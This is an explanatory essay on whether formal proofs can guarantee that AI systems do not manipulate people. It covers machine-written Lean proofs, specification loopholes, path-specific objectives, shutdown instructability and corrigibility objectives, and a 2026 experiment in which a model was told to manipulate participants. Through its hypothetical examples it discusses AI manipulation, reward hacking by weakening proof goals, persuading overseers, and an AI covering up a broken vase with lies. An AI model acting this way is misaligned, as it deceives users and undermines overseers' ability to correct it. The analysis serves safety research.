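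A cautious model doesn't have to simulate anyone's brain, though, which weakens Dickson's argument from complexity. Suppose a chatbot may send only messages from an approved list, and researchers have established that none of them raises a user's attachment to the chatbot by more than 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Then 100 messages cannot raise it by more than 10 points. The proof takes one line and requires no account of how attachment works. The only difficulty is establishing the 0.1-point limit for every user and every order of messages, which requires experiments. The proof would also limit only the amount of influence, whether or not it is manipulative, so the same approach would rule out a good tutor.

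Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm that could supply the missing judgement. An action harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. Each outcome has a score between 0 and 1, and the default is part of the model. They call this a starting point and admit that it is hard to apply in a complex world model. The definition doesn't settle the main question about manipulation, which is whether to score the outcome by the person's wishes before or after the influence. It would also permit tricking people into decisions that turn out well for them.

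They have a more general reply to anyone who thinks the world is too complex to model. The most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and an AI that can predict the world well enough to do that shows that accurate world models are possible. This argument is persuasive for an AI that plans a takeover but weaker for manipulation, which does not require an accurate model of people. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained manipulated people by learning whatever earned good ratings. A system needs only one message that works on one person to manipulate someone, but a proof that it won't has to cover every message it could send and everyone who might read it.

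## Whether machine-written proofs remove the obstacle

For decades most engineers avoided formal proofs because experts could take years to write them. In a 2024 reply to Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Steve Omohundro expected AI theorem provers to remove that labour and make proofs of safety possible. Dickson also expected AI to help with proving, but he thought the main difficulty was modelling the world and specifying harm. He expected AI to give little help with either until it was superintelligent, which he thought would be too late.

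### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year project to rewrite a proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

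Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of AI agents running one of the company's research models were the first to complete a Lean proof of the theorem, which took them 11 days. The proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and has 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. Humans contributed to the mathematics only by occasionally giving high-level instructions about what to work on next.

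Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run, in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, wrote a third as much text and produced a proof one-seventh as long. The agents had a head start because the researchers gave them 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

In October the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the Lean proof has about 43.1 million lines. It had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places.

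In the project most relevant to protecting infrastructure, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof (some 33 per instruction), a proof no team of people would write by hand. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed.

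Omohundro's forecast about the effort proofs require has therefore held up well. Whether Dickson's forecast about specifications has held up is harder to judge and depends on where the specifications in these projects came from.

| Project | Lines of proof | What the agents started from |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | The theorem, in one line, and a published proof to follow |
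| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | About 2 million | 60 statements, their definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | The theorem, a blueprint and the published literature |
| 123 software libraries | About 180 million | Tests that already existed for the libraries |

### Where the specifications came from

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the first run, records that people wrote no Lean except the statement of the goal. In ordinary notation, the goal is

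$$\forall a,b,c \ge 1,\ \forall n \ge 3:\quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

Anyone who knows school algebra can see that this statement is what Fermat meant. A separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly this statement. So nobody has to read the 13 million lines to know what they prove.

The agents wrote all the intermediate statements themselves and reviewed one another's work. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, and another agent found the mistake by computing that case. Even if nobody had noticed, the error could not have corrupted the final result, because the agents would have failed to prove the false lemma. A lemma that was true but too weak would not have supported the next step. Agents can safely write thousands of specifications if they are all steps toward proving a final statement that people understand and trust.

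Readers have more to check in the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement mentions sixteen infinite families of groups of one type and 26 exceptional groups, and each needs a definition. If one definition were wrong, Lean would have checked a slightly different theorem. Mathematicians can still compare the definitions with decades of literature on these groups.

In the software project, AI tools did produce specifications automatically. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. The researchers converted each test into a formal statement, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a similar tool for translating programs between programming languages. The tool derives the specification from the original source code, since a correct translation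 must behave like the original.

This is more help with specifications than Dickson's forecast would suggest. But in each case people had already expressed what they wanted as a test or a working program, which a machine could use. A crash is also the same kind of event in every library, so it didn't need 123 separate definitions. Manipulation has no equivalent, because a conversation in which someone is being manipulated may look like any other, whereas a program that crashes stops running.

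### A cancellation assistant that meets its specification

Suppose a company wants a program that helps customers cancel their subscriptions. Someone writes this specification, in which $c$ is any conversation with a customer:

$$\forall c:\quad \mathrm{Confirmed}(c) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Cancelled}(c).$$

If the customer confirms that they want to cancel, the program cancels the subscription. This seems to be what the company wants, and a manager would probably approve it.

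A program could answer every request with another question about why the customer is unhappy, and never show the button for confirming. No customer could then confirm, so nobody could cancel. The specification would still hold, because its left-hand side would be false in every conversation. The proof is trivial, and Lean would accept it.

A reviewer who notices this can add a requirement that the button appear by the program's second reply. A new program meets this requirement but displays "This account holds 214 photos of your children" above the button. The number is correct. Some customers reconsider and close the window, even though the program has satisfied both requirements.

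Banning the sentence about losing photos would also remove a useful warning. If cancelling would delete the photos, a customer who had forgotten about them would be glad to be told. If the company keeps the photos for a year anyway, the same sentence is there to make people hesitate. The specification covers what the program does after customers decide, but the harm happens while they are deciding. To cover that, someone has to define which ways of influencing the decision are acceptable, which is the problem of defining manipulation again.

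The company can easily avoid the problem in this program by requiring the second reply to contain the button and one fixed, approved notice. It cannot do the same for an assistant that is supposed to answer whatever people ask.

### How well AI writes specifications

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but most of their evidence comes from other people's research.

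An example from Cornish and colleagues has the same flaw as the first cancellation program. They gave an AI system a deliberately false statement to translate into Lean, that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct value is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The system's translation declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the condition is never met and the translated statement can be proved, even though the original is false. The fault was most common in the systems that were best at translating correct statements.

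Such faults are common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level statements passed Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5% of its statements were faithful to the original mathematics. For software, they cite research in which AI-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Using a second model as the auditor helps only partly, since AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

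Formal models that AI writes of existing systems are no better. Researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database program keeps its copies in agreement. It produced essentially the textbook description of the general method, which passed every check but had little to do with the program. Across the leading AI models tested, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. This supports Dickson's view that modelling is the harder part. The AI models could at least read the code, but a world model for a chatbot would have to describe people, for whom no code exists.

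An AI-written model can help find bugs even when it is wrong in places, because people can check each suspected bug in the real program. Tolmach and Klaus mention an engineer who asked Claude to formalise some of Anthropic's software and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. But the whole model has to be right to show that a program has no bugs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but puts little trust in the label "verified" alone, since people use it for very different things.

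These scores will probably rise quickly, as most measures of AI ability have. An AI that could perfectly translate any clear English sentence into a formal one would fix the arithmetic example, because everyone agrees on what the sentence about $3^x$ meant and can see that the translation changed it. But it would not settle whether the estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing is manipulating the buyers. People who understand that case completely still disagree, so there is no agreed meaning for an AI to translate.

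Incentives are also a problem. As Tolmach and Klaus point out, an agent rewarded for completing proofs can gain by weakening the statement it has to prove. Developers can avoid this in mathematics by fixing the final statement in advance, as Anthropic did, but not if they are asking the AI to find that statement.

### Whether AI could find the definition of manipulation

AI might still do more than translate. The 2026 results show that large groups of agents can do months or years of searching for ideas in a few days, and such a search might find a definition of manipulation. RESI's comparison with cryptography supports this hope, since the definition of secrecy came as a surprise. Agents could also look for flaws in one another's proposals, and a few of them would probably have needed only an afternoon to find the flaw in Max Harms's formula for human power.

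It is hard to recognise a good definition of manipulation. When an agent in the Fermat project found a counterexample, any other agent could check it by repeating the computation. The failure of Harms's formula could also be checked, because everyone agreed that ruin was bad. A counterexample to a definition of manipulation is a conversation that the definition misclassifies, and someone has to judge the conversation to know that. For now a person makes that judgement, and a persuasive system can influence it.

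If developers train an AI to propose definitions of manipulation and reward it when reviewers approve of them, the AI has an incentive to influence the reviewers. It might describe the hard cases in a way that makes its definition look natural, or mention only the cases that the definition gets right, and it could do either without saying anything false. If its definition left out this kind of selective argument, the reviewers would have trouble noticing the omission, because the argument would already have persuaded them. Developers could trust the proposal if they had a proof that the AI was not manipulating the reviewers, but they would need a definition of manipulation before they could write that proof.

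A flaw in Lean shows how much easier it is to deal with an unreliable machine. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) revealed a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof appear as checked. A patch fixed the bug. Anthropic had also run its own proof through a second checker, which accepted every step. Other programmers had written that checker independently in another language, so the two programs were unlikely to share a bug.

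Adding a second human reviewer gives less protection, because reviewers tend to find the same things flattering, moving or convincing, so an argument that misleads one may well mislead the rest. If AI reviewers replace them, it is unclear how anyone would know that they apply the right standard, since that standard would again have to come from people.

Developers can reduce the problem. They could ask people to judge a large set of conversations before any AI has proposed a definition, so that the proposal cannot affect their verdicts. They could also choose those conversations themselves, give the AI that drafts the definition no reward for approval, and require a definition short enough to read. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan already limits AI to a supporting role in writing specifications. But verdicts collected in advance cover only the kinds of influence people thought to include, and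 an optimising system will search for others.

Checking the agents' proofs also wouldn't show how the agents had dealt with the people around them. Anthropic's second Fermat project had a trusted theorem statement and a reliable proof checker, and the agents wrote only mathematics. Even so, Martin describes isolating every agent from the internet, screening each command before it ran and reviewing all the agents' actions afterwards. A team of agents drafting a definition of manipulation would need at least as much supervision, and it could also influence its supervisors.

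## Narrower properties that can be proved

Without fully defining manipulation, developers can still prove a narrower, exactly defined property that rules out some of the ways an AI could manipulate people. The best-developed results concern a system's incentive to change someone's mind, a person's control over shutdown, and the priority an assistant gives to obedience and honesty over its task.

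### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows how a system's decisions affect its score. It has nodes for the decisions, the score and whatever lies between them. An arrow from one node to another stands for a direct effect.

A diagram for a news app might have three nodes: the article the app recommends, the reader's political views, and clicks. One arrow runs from the article to clicks, because some articles attract more clicks than others. Another runs from the article to the reader's views, and a third runs from those views to clicks, because readers with strong views click more predictably. The app can therefore get clicks by recommending an article that suits the reader or by shifting the reader's views to match its articles.

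When changing the reader is a means to a higher score, the app has what researchers call an instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved in *Agent Incentives* (2021) that a diagram allows such an incentive over a node exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that node to the score. Checking for such a path needs no numbers, but it does not show how strong the incentive is.

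### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove this incentive by changing how the system calculates its score. They call a part of the system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

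The designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and estimate what the delicate state $Z$ would be if the system took it. They then score every action $a$ as if the delicate state had turned out that way:

$$\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar a}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathcal{U}(a, Z_a).$$

An inflammatory article can still change the reader's views, but the app gets credit only for the clicks it would have received if those views had developed as they would under the default. Defining this score doesn't require anyone to decide which political views are good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system optimising it has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state, which here is the reader's views.

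They illustrate this with an agent that scores points by reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the score as if the person stayed on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route.

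In another version, the agent acts at random one time in ten, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. When that happens, it takes the short way because the path is clear. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers want. It is less attractive when the delicate state is someone's mind, because an assistant that had accidentally made a user dependent would treat the dependence as a fact about the user and keep catering to it.

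A path-specific objective uses much the same idea as Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts reward, so it has the same weakness and would still push Derek into becoming a poet.

### Influence without an incentive

A system with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, which requires the system's unintended influence to be unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling.

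They tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But the preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they like, which is enough to narrow their tastes. Similarly, if the articles a reader finds most interesting are also radicalising, an app that only tries to interest the reader will radicalise them.

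One example can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove. The designers also need a way to observe beliefs and preferences. When effects build up over several steps, no experiment can measure what would have happened under the default, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

The method would not have prevented the harmful advice in Williams and colleagues' therapy chats. The model there did not have to change its users' preferences, so a score based on their unchanged preferences would have rewarded the same advice.

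### The adviser who should care about understanding

Byrnes objects that a good adviser must care whether the listener understands. An adviser with no incentive to affect what people believe has no incentive to explain anything to them.

Suppose an AI can explain a loan contract to a customer. The customer's decision is worth 10 if they understand the contract and 0 if they don't. An explanation raises the share of customers who understand it from 20% to 90%, but takes time valued at 1. Under the ordinary score, explaining is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and staying silent is worth 2. If the designers treat the customer's understanding as delicate and silence as the default, the AI gets no credit for improving that understanding. Explaining is then worth 2 − 1 = 1, so the AI stays silent.

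The designers could protect the customer's preferences but not the customer's understanding. The AI would then have a reason to explain, but also to do anything else that raises its measure of understanding. If the measure is how confident customers say they feel, reassuring them may work better than informing them. The designers would also need a rule for separating understanding from preferences, which is as difficult as separating values from plans in Harms's proposal. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

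### Keeping the person able to say stop

A narrower guarantee would cover only the decision to switch the system off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the person does not ask to stop, or it could ignore a request to stop and open a new chat window.

Their model follows a chain from the AI's early behaviour to the person's request $H$, the AI's response, whether it shuts down ($S$), and the person's utility $U$. A request to shut down is $H=0$, and $S=0$ means that the AI and any agents it has created have stopped. They call an AI shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

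- Obedience: $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. The AI shuts down whenever the person asks, including in situations where this person would not normally ask.
- Vigilance: the AI ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them on average, given what they can observe.
- Caution: $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$. If the AI shuts down, the person's average utility is at least zero, the level that counts as neutral.

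Without the last condition, the AI could keep running by making itself indispensable, so that nobody could afford to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an AI gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. When shutdown would be better, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient AI complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The person therefore does at least as well on average as if the AI always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least zero.

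They also prove a result about autonomy. An AI is non-obstructive if a person who changed their mind about what they want would still do at least as well with the AI as if it had shut down. Obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to being non-obstructive for every change of mind that does not make the person less vigilant. This excludes some AIs that look helpful. For example, a chatbot might manipulate its user and ignore their requests, but correctly work out what they want and shut down whenever that is best. The user benefits for now, but if they come to care about being obeyed, the chatbot scores −1 by their new standard, while shutting down would score 0.

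The vigilance condition means developers do not have to define manipulation or classify each kind of influence. They only have to show that the person still asks for shutdown when they should. According to Carey and Everitt, a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. They accept that it could still alter the person's mood or preferences, or influence instructions about other things. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, or even manipulate the person into being vigilant.

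### A lie that meets all three conditions

The definition permits more deception than this account suggests, because it measures vigilance by averages. Suppose a health chatbot benefits nine in ten users by 10 units each and harms the tenth by 50, while shutdown is worth 0 to everyone. The chatbot can identify the users it harms, but they cannot, and it tells everyone, "You are one of the people I can help."

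On average, a user who hears this sentence gains $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ from continuing. Nobody needs to ask for shutdown, so the users count as vigilant. The chatbot would obey if asked, and shutting down would do no harm. It therefore meets all three conditions while lying to one user in ten. An honest chatbot would let those users leave, and the average would rise to 9. The theorem still holds, because users benefit on average, but it rules out only deception that makes continuing harmful on average for people with the same information.

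The definition is also difficult to use, because vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person. Carey and Everitt point out that developers who knew the person's utility function could simply build an AI to maximise it. In practice, developers would have to approximate both conditions, for example by having other AIs debate a plan's merits in front of the person.

One older method, causal indifference, avoids some of these difficulties. It uses a path-specific objective that trains the AI as if nothing it does could affect whether the person asks for shutdown. Carey and Everitt show that this produces a shutdown-instructable AI if indifference to the request also leads to vigilance and caution. That is a strong assumption, because an indifferent AI, like the silent loan adviser, has no reason to tell the person what they need to know.

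### The cost of aligning to many values

Aran Nayebi argues for small targets of this kind on more general grounds. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of communication. A group of $N$ agents, some of them human, exchange messages until they approximately agree, to within $\varepsilon$, on each of $M$ objectives. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is at least of the order of

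$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

This holds even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

The number of bits required grows in proportion to the number of values, which is manageable on its own but becomes prohibitive if people need a separate objective for every situation. A hundred yes-or-no facts can describe about $10^{30}$ situations. Real human values probably have much more structure than that, and a language model's training text already contains a lot of information about them. The theorem therefore shows that aligning an AI to all human values could be intractable in the worst case, but not that it is intractable for the values people actually have.

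Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting mistakes in its objective, is "globally inevitable" when the range of situations is large and developers can sample only some of them. This is because samples miss rare situations with large losses. If one conversation in ten million goes badly wrong, a sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. This is good advice for a system that controls a reactor, but manipulation can happen in almost any conversation, so it is harder to know where to look.

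### Objectives in strict priority

Nayebi's answer to these bounds is to align AI to a few values that keep people in control. Nayebi gives an assistant five separate objectives:

1. It waits for approval before acting, scoring +1 if it waits and −1 if it acts or turns itself off.
2. It keeps the shutdown button working.
3. It tells the truth, scoring +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
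4. It keeps its impact low, by a version of attainable utility preservation.
5. It does its ordinary task, for a score between $-B$ and $B$.

The assistant maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never compensate for a violation of the other four. If $B = 1$, for example, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are sufficient. A lie lowers the third score from +1 to −1, which reduces the sum by $2 \times 4 = 8$. The assistant could gain at most 3 from lower impact and 2 from the task, so lying always leaves it with a lower total. Acting without approval loses 14 and could gain at most 13.

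Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the shutdown button working, sends only true messages and minimises its impact. It pursues the task only within those limits. Together with a rule that any agents the assistant creates inherit its objectives, these behaviours are meant to satisfy all five shutdown desiderata that Soares and colleagues set out.

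Nayebi says earlier proposals only partly met these desiderata, but in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman had already constructed agents that he said met all five. He also describes an agent that provably meets all five but is still less corrigible than people would want, so meeting them is weaker evidence of corrigibility than it sounds.

### How manipulation enters Nayebi's proof

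None of the five objectives penalises manipulation as such. Truthfulness and low impact serve as proxies for it, and the proof itself shows how much they leave out. Once the assistant has satisfied the first four objectives, it chooses the true message $m$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\mathrm{ON}\mid m)\,u_a + \Pr(\mathrm{OFF}\mid m)\,u_o\big].$$

ON means the person approves the action, and OFF means they shut the assistant down. The task is worth $u_a$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o$ if it does not. The assistant therefore has an influence incentive, meaning that it chooses its words partly for their effect on the person's decision.

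Suppose an assistant scores 1 if its owner approves a subscription renewal and 0 otherwise. 50% of owners approve after a neutral question, and 80% approve after a true remark about the family photos in the account. If the low-impact objective treats the two messages alike, the optimal assistant mentions the photos.

Nayebi says that the low-impact objective blocks statements that are true but mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on what the designers tell it to measure. One of his suggested measures is

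$$\max_{\pi_{\mathrm{env}}}\Pr\big[\text{the assistant is off within } k \text{ steps}\big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{env}}$ covers everything that people and the rest of the environment might do. Nayebi describes this as penalising any change the assistant causes in the probability that someone switches it off. But the formula takes a maximum over everything people could do, so it stays at 1 as long as the button works and someone can reach it. If the assistant talks its owner out of pressing the button, the owner still could press it, so the measure does not change and there is no penalty.

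Penalising changes in the actual probability of a press would catch this persuasion, but it would also penalise the truthful warning about the crane, so neither version distinguishes manipulation from advice.

Nayebi also proves that the person benefits on average in a single round, but only by assuming that the person is vigilant. Carey and Everitt instead make the AI responsible for ensuring vigilance. An assistant that picks the most persuasive truths may make Nayebi's assumption false. In his example of what happens without vigilance, the person approves everything, and a fully corrigible assistant carries out an action worth −2 when shutting down would have been worth −1.

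### Errors and longer conversations

A real assistant would have to learn these objectives from data, so Nayebi also bounds the effect of mistakes. In a single round, the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has too much impact is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{model}}).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned score, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ is how far the assistant's plan falls short of the best one, and $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, $C$ is about 2.3, so if both errors are 0.001, the probability of failure is at most 1.2%. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which can be small even if a few cases are badly wrong, but $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{model}}$ has to cover every case.

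The guarantee weakens quickly over several rounds. Nayebi bounds the probability of any failure in $T$ rounds by a multiple of the error times

$$1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a point in the next round counts compared with a point now. The bound grows in proportion to the error but exponentially with the number of rounds.

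The theorem also requires $\gamma$ to be small. Each safety margin must exceed $x$, the most that later rounds could change the score, and $x$ equals $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights, with $B\alpha_5$ as the task's term. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for $\gamma$ up to 1/3 in the best case, but his conditions require $\alpha_2$, $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_4$ to exceed $x$ and $\alpha_1$ to exceed $2x$. The sum therefore exceeds $5x$, which is possible only if $\gamma < 1/11$. The assistant would then have to value a point in the next round at less than a tenth of a point now. With $\gamma$ that small, the series above exceeds 2.5 billion after ten rounds, so the bound is uninformative unless the error is extraordinarily small. For larger $\gamma$, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but he does not show how the clipped rewards would keep the required margins.

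These bounds may be far too pessimistic. Each safety objective judges one round at a time, and an assistant can satisfy the first objective by waiting, however long the conversation lasts. With no errors, the same theorem gives a failure probability of zero. But no one could use it to certify a real assistant for a ten-message conversation.

Two related results are also weak. Nayebi measures the loss of human control on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant commits none of the failures above, the probability that this measure ever exceeds $\lambda$ over $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For a level of 0.9 over ten rounds, that guarantees only a probability of at most 96%. His multi-round guarantee that the person benefits applies only if every safe round brings the greatest possible benefit, and even then it allows no error.

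Because no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system will ever violate corrigibility, Nayebi proposes checking a limited number of steps. He wants to verify that the probability of a violation within those steps is zero. But the check in his proof runs the system repeatedly, estimates how often violations occur, and passes the system if the estimate is below one quarter. A system that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would usually pass. A stricter threshold would help, though no number of runs can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. A true statement that persuades someone would not count as a violation unless the designers had already classed it as a loss of control.

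The 2025 version of the paper suggested ways to measure all five objectives in current language models, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. The version Nayebi published in February 2026 is more cautious and says that the results are not a ready-made solution for these models.

### Comparing and combining the results

| | Path-specific objectives | Shutdown instructability | Nayebi's five objectives |
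|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Farquhar and colleagues | Carey and Everitt | Nayebi |
| What the theorem establishes | The system gains nothing by changing a chosen part of the person's state | The person benefits on average and can still stop the AI after a change of mind | An optimal assistant waits, keeps the button working, tells the truth and limits its impact |
| Main assumptions | A correct diagram and a good estimate of the default; safety also needs stability | The AI ensures vigilance, which depends on what is good for the person | Exact scores or very small errors; a vigilant person, for the claim about benefit |
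| How non-manipulation enters | As a theorem about one incentive | As a condition on the person's requests | Through two proxies, truthfulness and low impact |
| Manipulation that remains possible | Side effects, and exploiting weaknesses people already have | Influence on other decisions, and lies that do no harm on average | Selective or emotionally loaded truths |

One result could fill some of the gaps in another. Developers could give the subscription assistant Nayebi's five objectives but calculate its task score as if its choice of words had no effect on the owner's decision. The assistant would then gain nothing by mentioning the photos, even to warn an owner who was about to lose them.

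The developers could restore the useful part of that incentive by requiring an accurate statement of what will happen to the photos. This requirement, like the fixed notice in the cancellation program, works only when people know in advance what the owner needs to be told. They often do for a subscription, a loan or a medical consent form.

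## What evidence can add when proof runs out

Most people can recognise a guilt trip or a high-pressure sale without a definition of manipulation. If developers can train an AI to recognise manipulation as people do, they may not need to specify in advance what it should say in every conversation. But they would need evidence that the training had worked.

### Judging manipulation without a definition

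One commenter on Byrnes's essay agrees that no sharp line separates help from manipulation, but thinks people can draw the line case by case. The result would not be perfect, but the commenter expects people would be satisfied with it both in advance and in hindsight.

Paul Christiano argues that a rough standard may be enough even for an AI far more capable than people. He wants an AI that keeps people informed and in control, and thinks a human-level sense of what that means may suffice. In his example, an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It can do one of four things:

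1. It tells the owner.
2. It clears up the pieces and keeps quiet.
3. It makes a weak attempt to hide the evidence.
4. It buys a similar vase and covers up the accident with an elaborate set of lies.

The owner likes the first option best and each later one less, but gives the fourth the highest rating because they notice nothing wrong. Highly rated behaviour therefore falls into two groups, honesty and thorough deception, with poorly rated behaviour in between. Many rough definitions would separate the two groups, because hardly any highly rated behaviour is near the boundary.

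Christiano does not claim to have a reliable way to keep an AI in the honest group, and another commenter doubted that the groups would stay separate among complicated real-world plans. The argument also depends on people disliking small deceptions. But they may enjoy a little flattery and enjoy a lot of it even more, so ratings might never drop as advice moves from honest to heavily manipulative, and the exact position of the line would matter again.

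Peter McCluskey, reviewing Harms's work on corrigibility, praised the proposal but paid little attention to the mathematics. He was unsure why formalism would matter for how developers build AI now. He is also more optimistic than Harms about current methods such as constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. McCluskey has a point, since developers do not build language models by giving them a utility function to maximise. But they still have to find out what a model has learned from training.

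### How a learned standard can drift

Byrnes's worry that an AI might gradually shift people's norms also applies to a standard the AI learns from those people. Suppose developers retrain an adviser every year on new human verdicts, while its influence makes people tolerate slightly more pressure each year. The adviser agrees with its judges at every annual check, but after twenty years it may be doing things that the original judges would have called manipulation.

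Byrnes thinks people should judge an influence before it happens, because someone who has been brainwashed will be glad of it afterwards. Developers could go further and never update the original verdicts. This would stop the drift, but it is a form of the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues described. For example, people in 1950 might well have approved of cigarette advertisements featuring doctors, and their verdicts would still apply today.

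A more ambitious reply is that an AI could learn a standard that does not depend on current opinion. In *Dialogue*, a conversation with Dalrymple about whether goodness is a natural concept, one speaker proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models went from merely mirroring human values to understanding what it means to be good. If this is true, a change in public opinion would not change the model's standard. But understanding a concept does not guarantee acting on it, and a model that understands manipulation well can also manipulate well if asked.

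### An experiment with 10,101 people

In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a study in which they asked Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people and tested it on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The paper defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It counts an attempt as a harm even if it fails. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits such techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

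This is close to the definition of manipulation as bypassing reason, which Klenk found both too narrow and too broad. An experiment that uses an imperfect definition can still be informative if readers know what the researchers measured.

Participants first rated their position, from 0 to 100, on a public policy, a choice between a safer and a riskier investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges. In one group, the model had a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side and was instructed not to deceive them or invent misinformation. In the other, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. Participants then rated their position again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for the study.

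The table shows how many of those who began on the opposite side switched to the side the cards or the model favoured.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was most effective in finance, where it also affected what people did with real money. Among those who talked to the model told to manipulate, 62% staked an extra bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In health, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Participants found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, and the health cards, which looked like reviews from ordinary users, were unusually persuasive.

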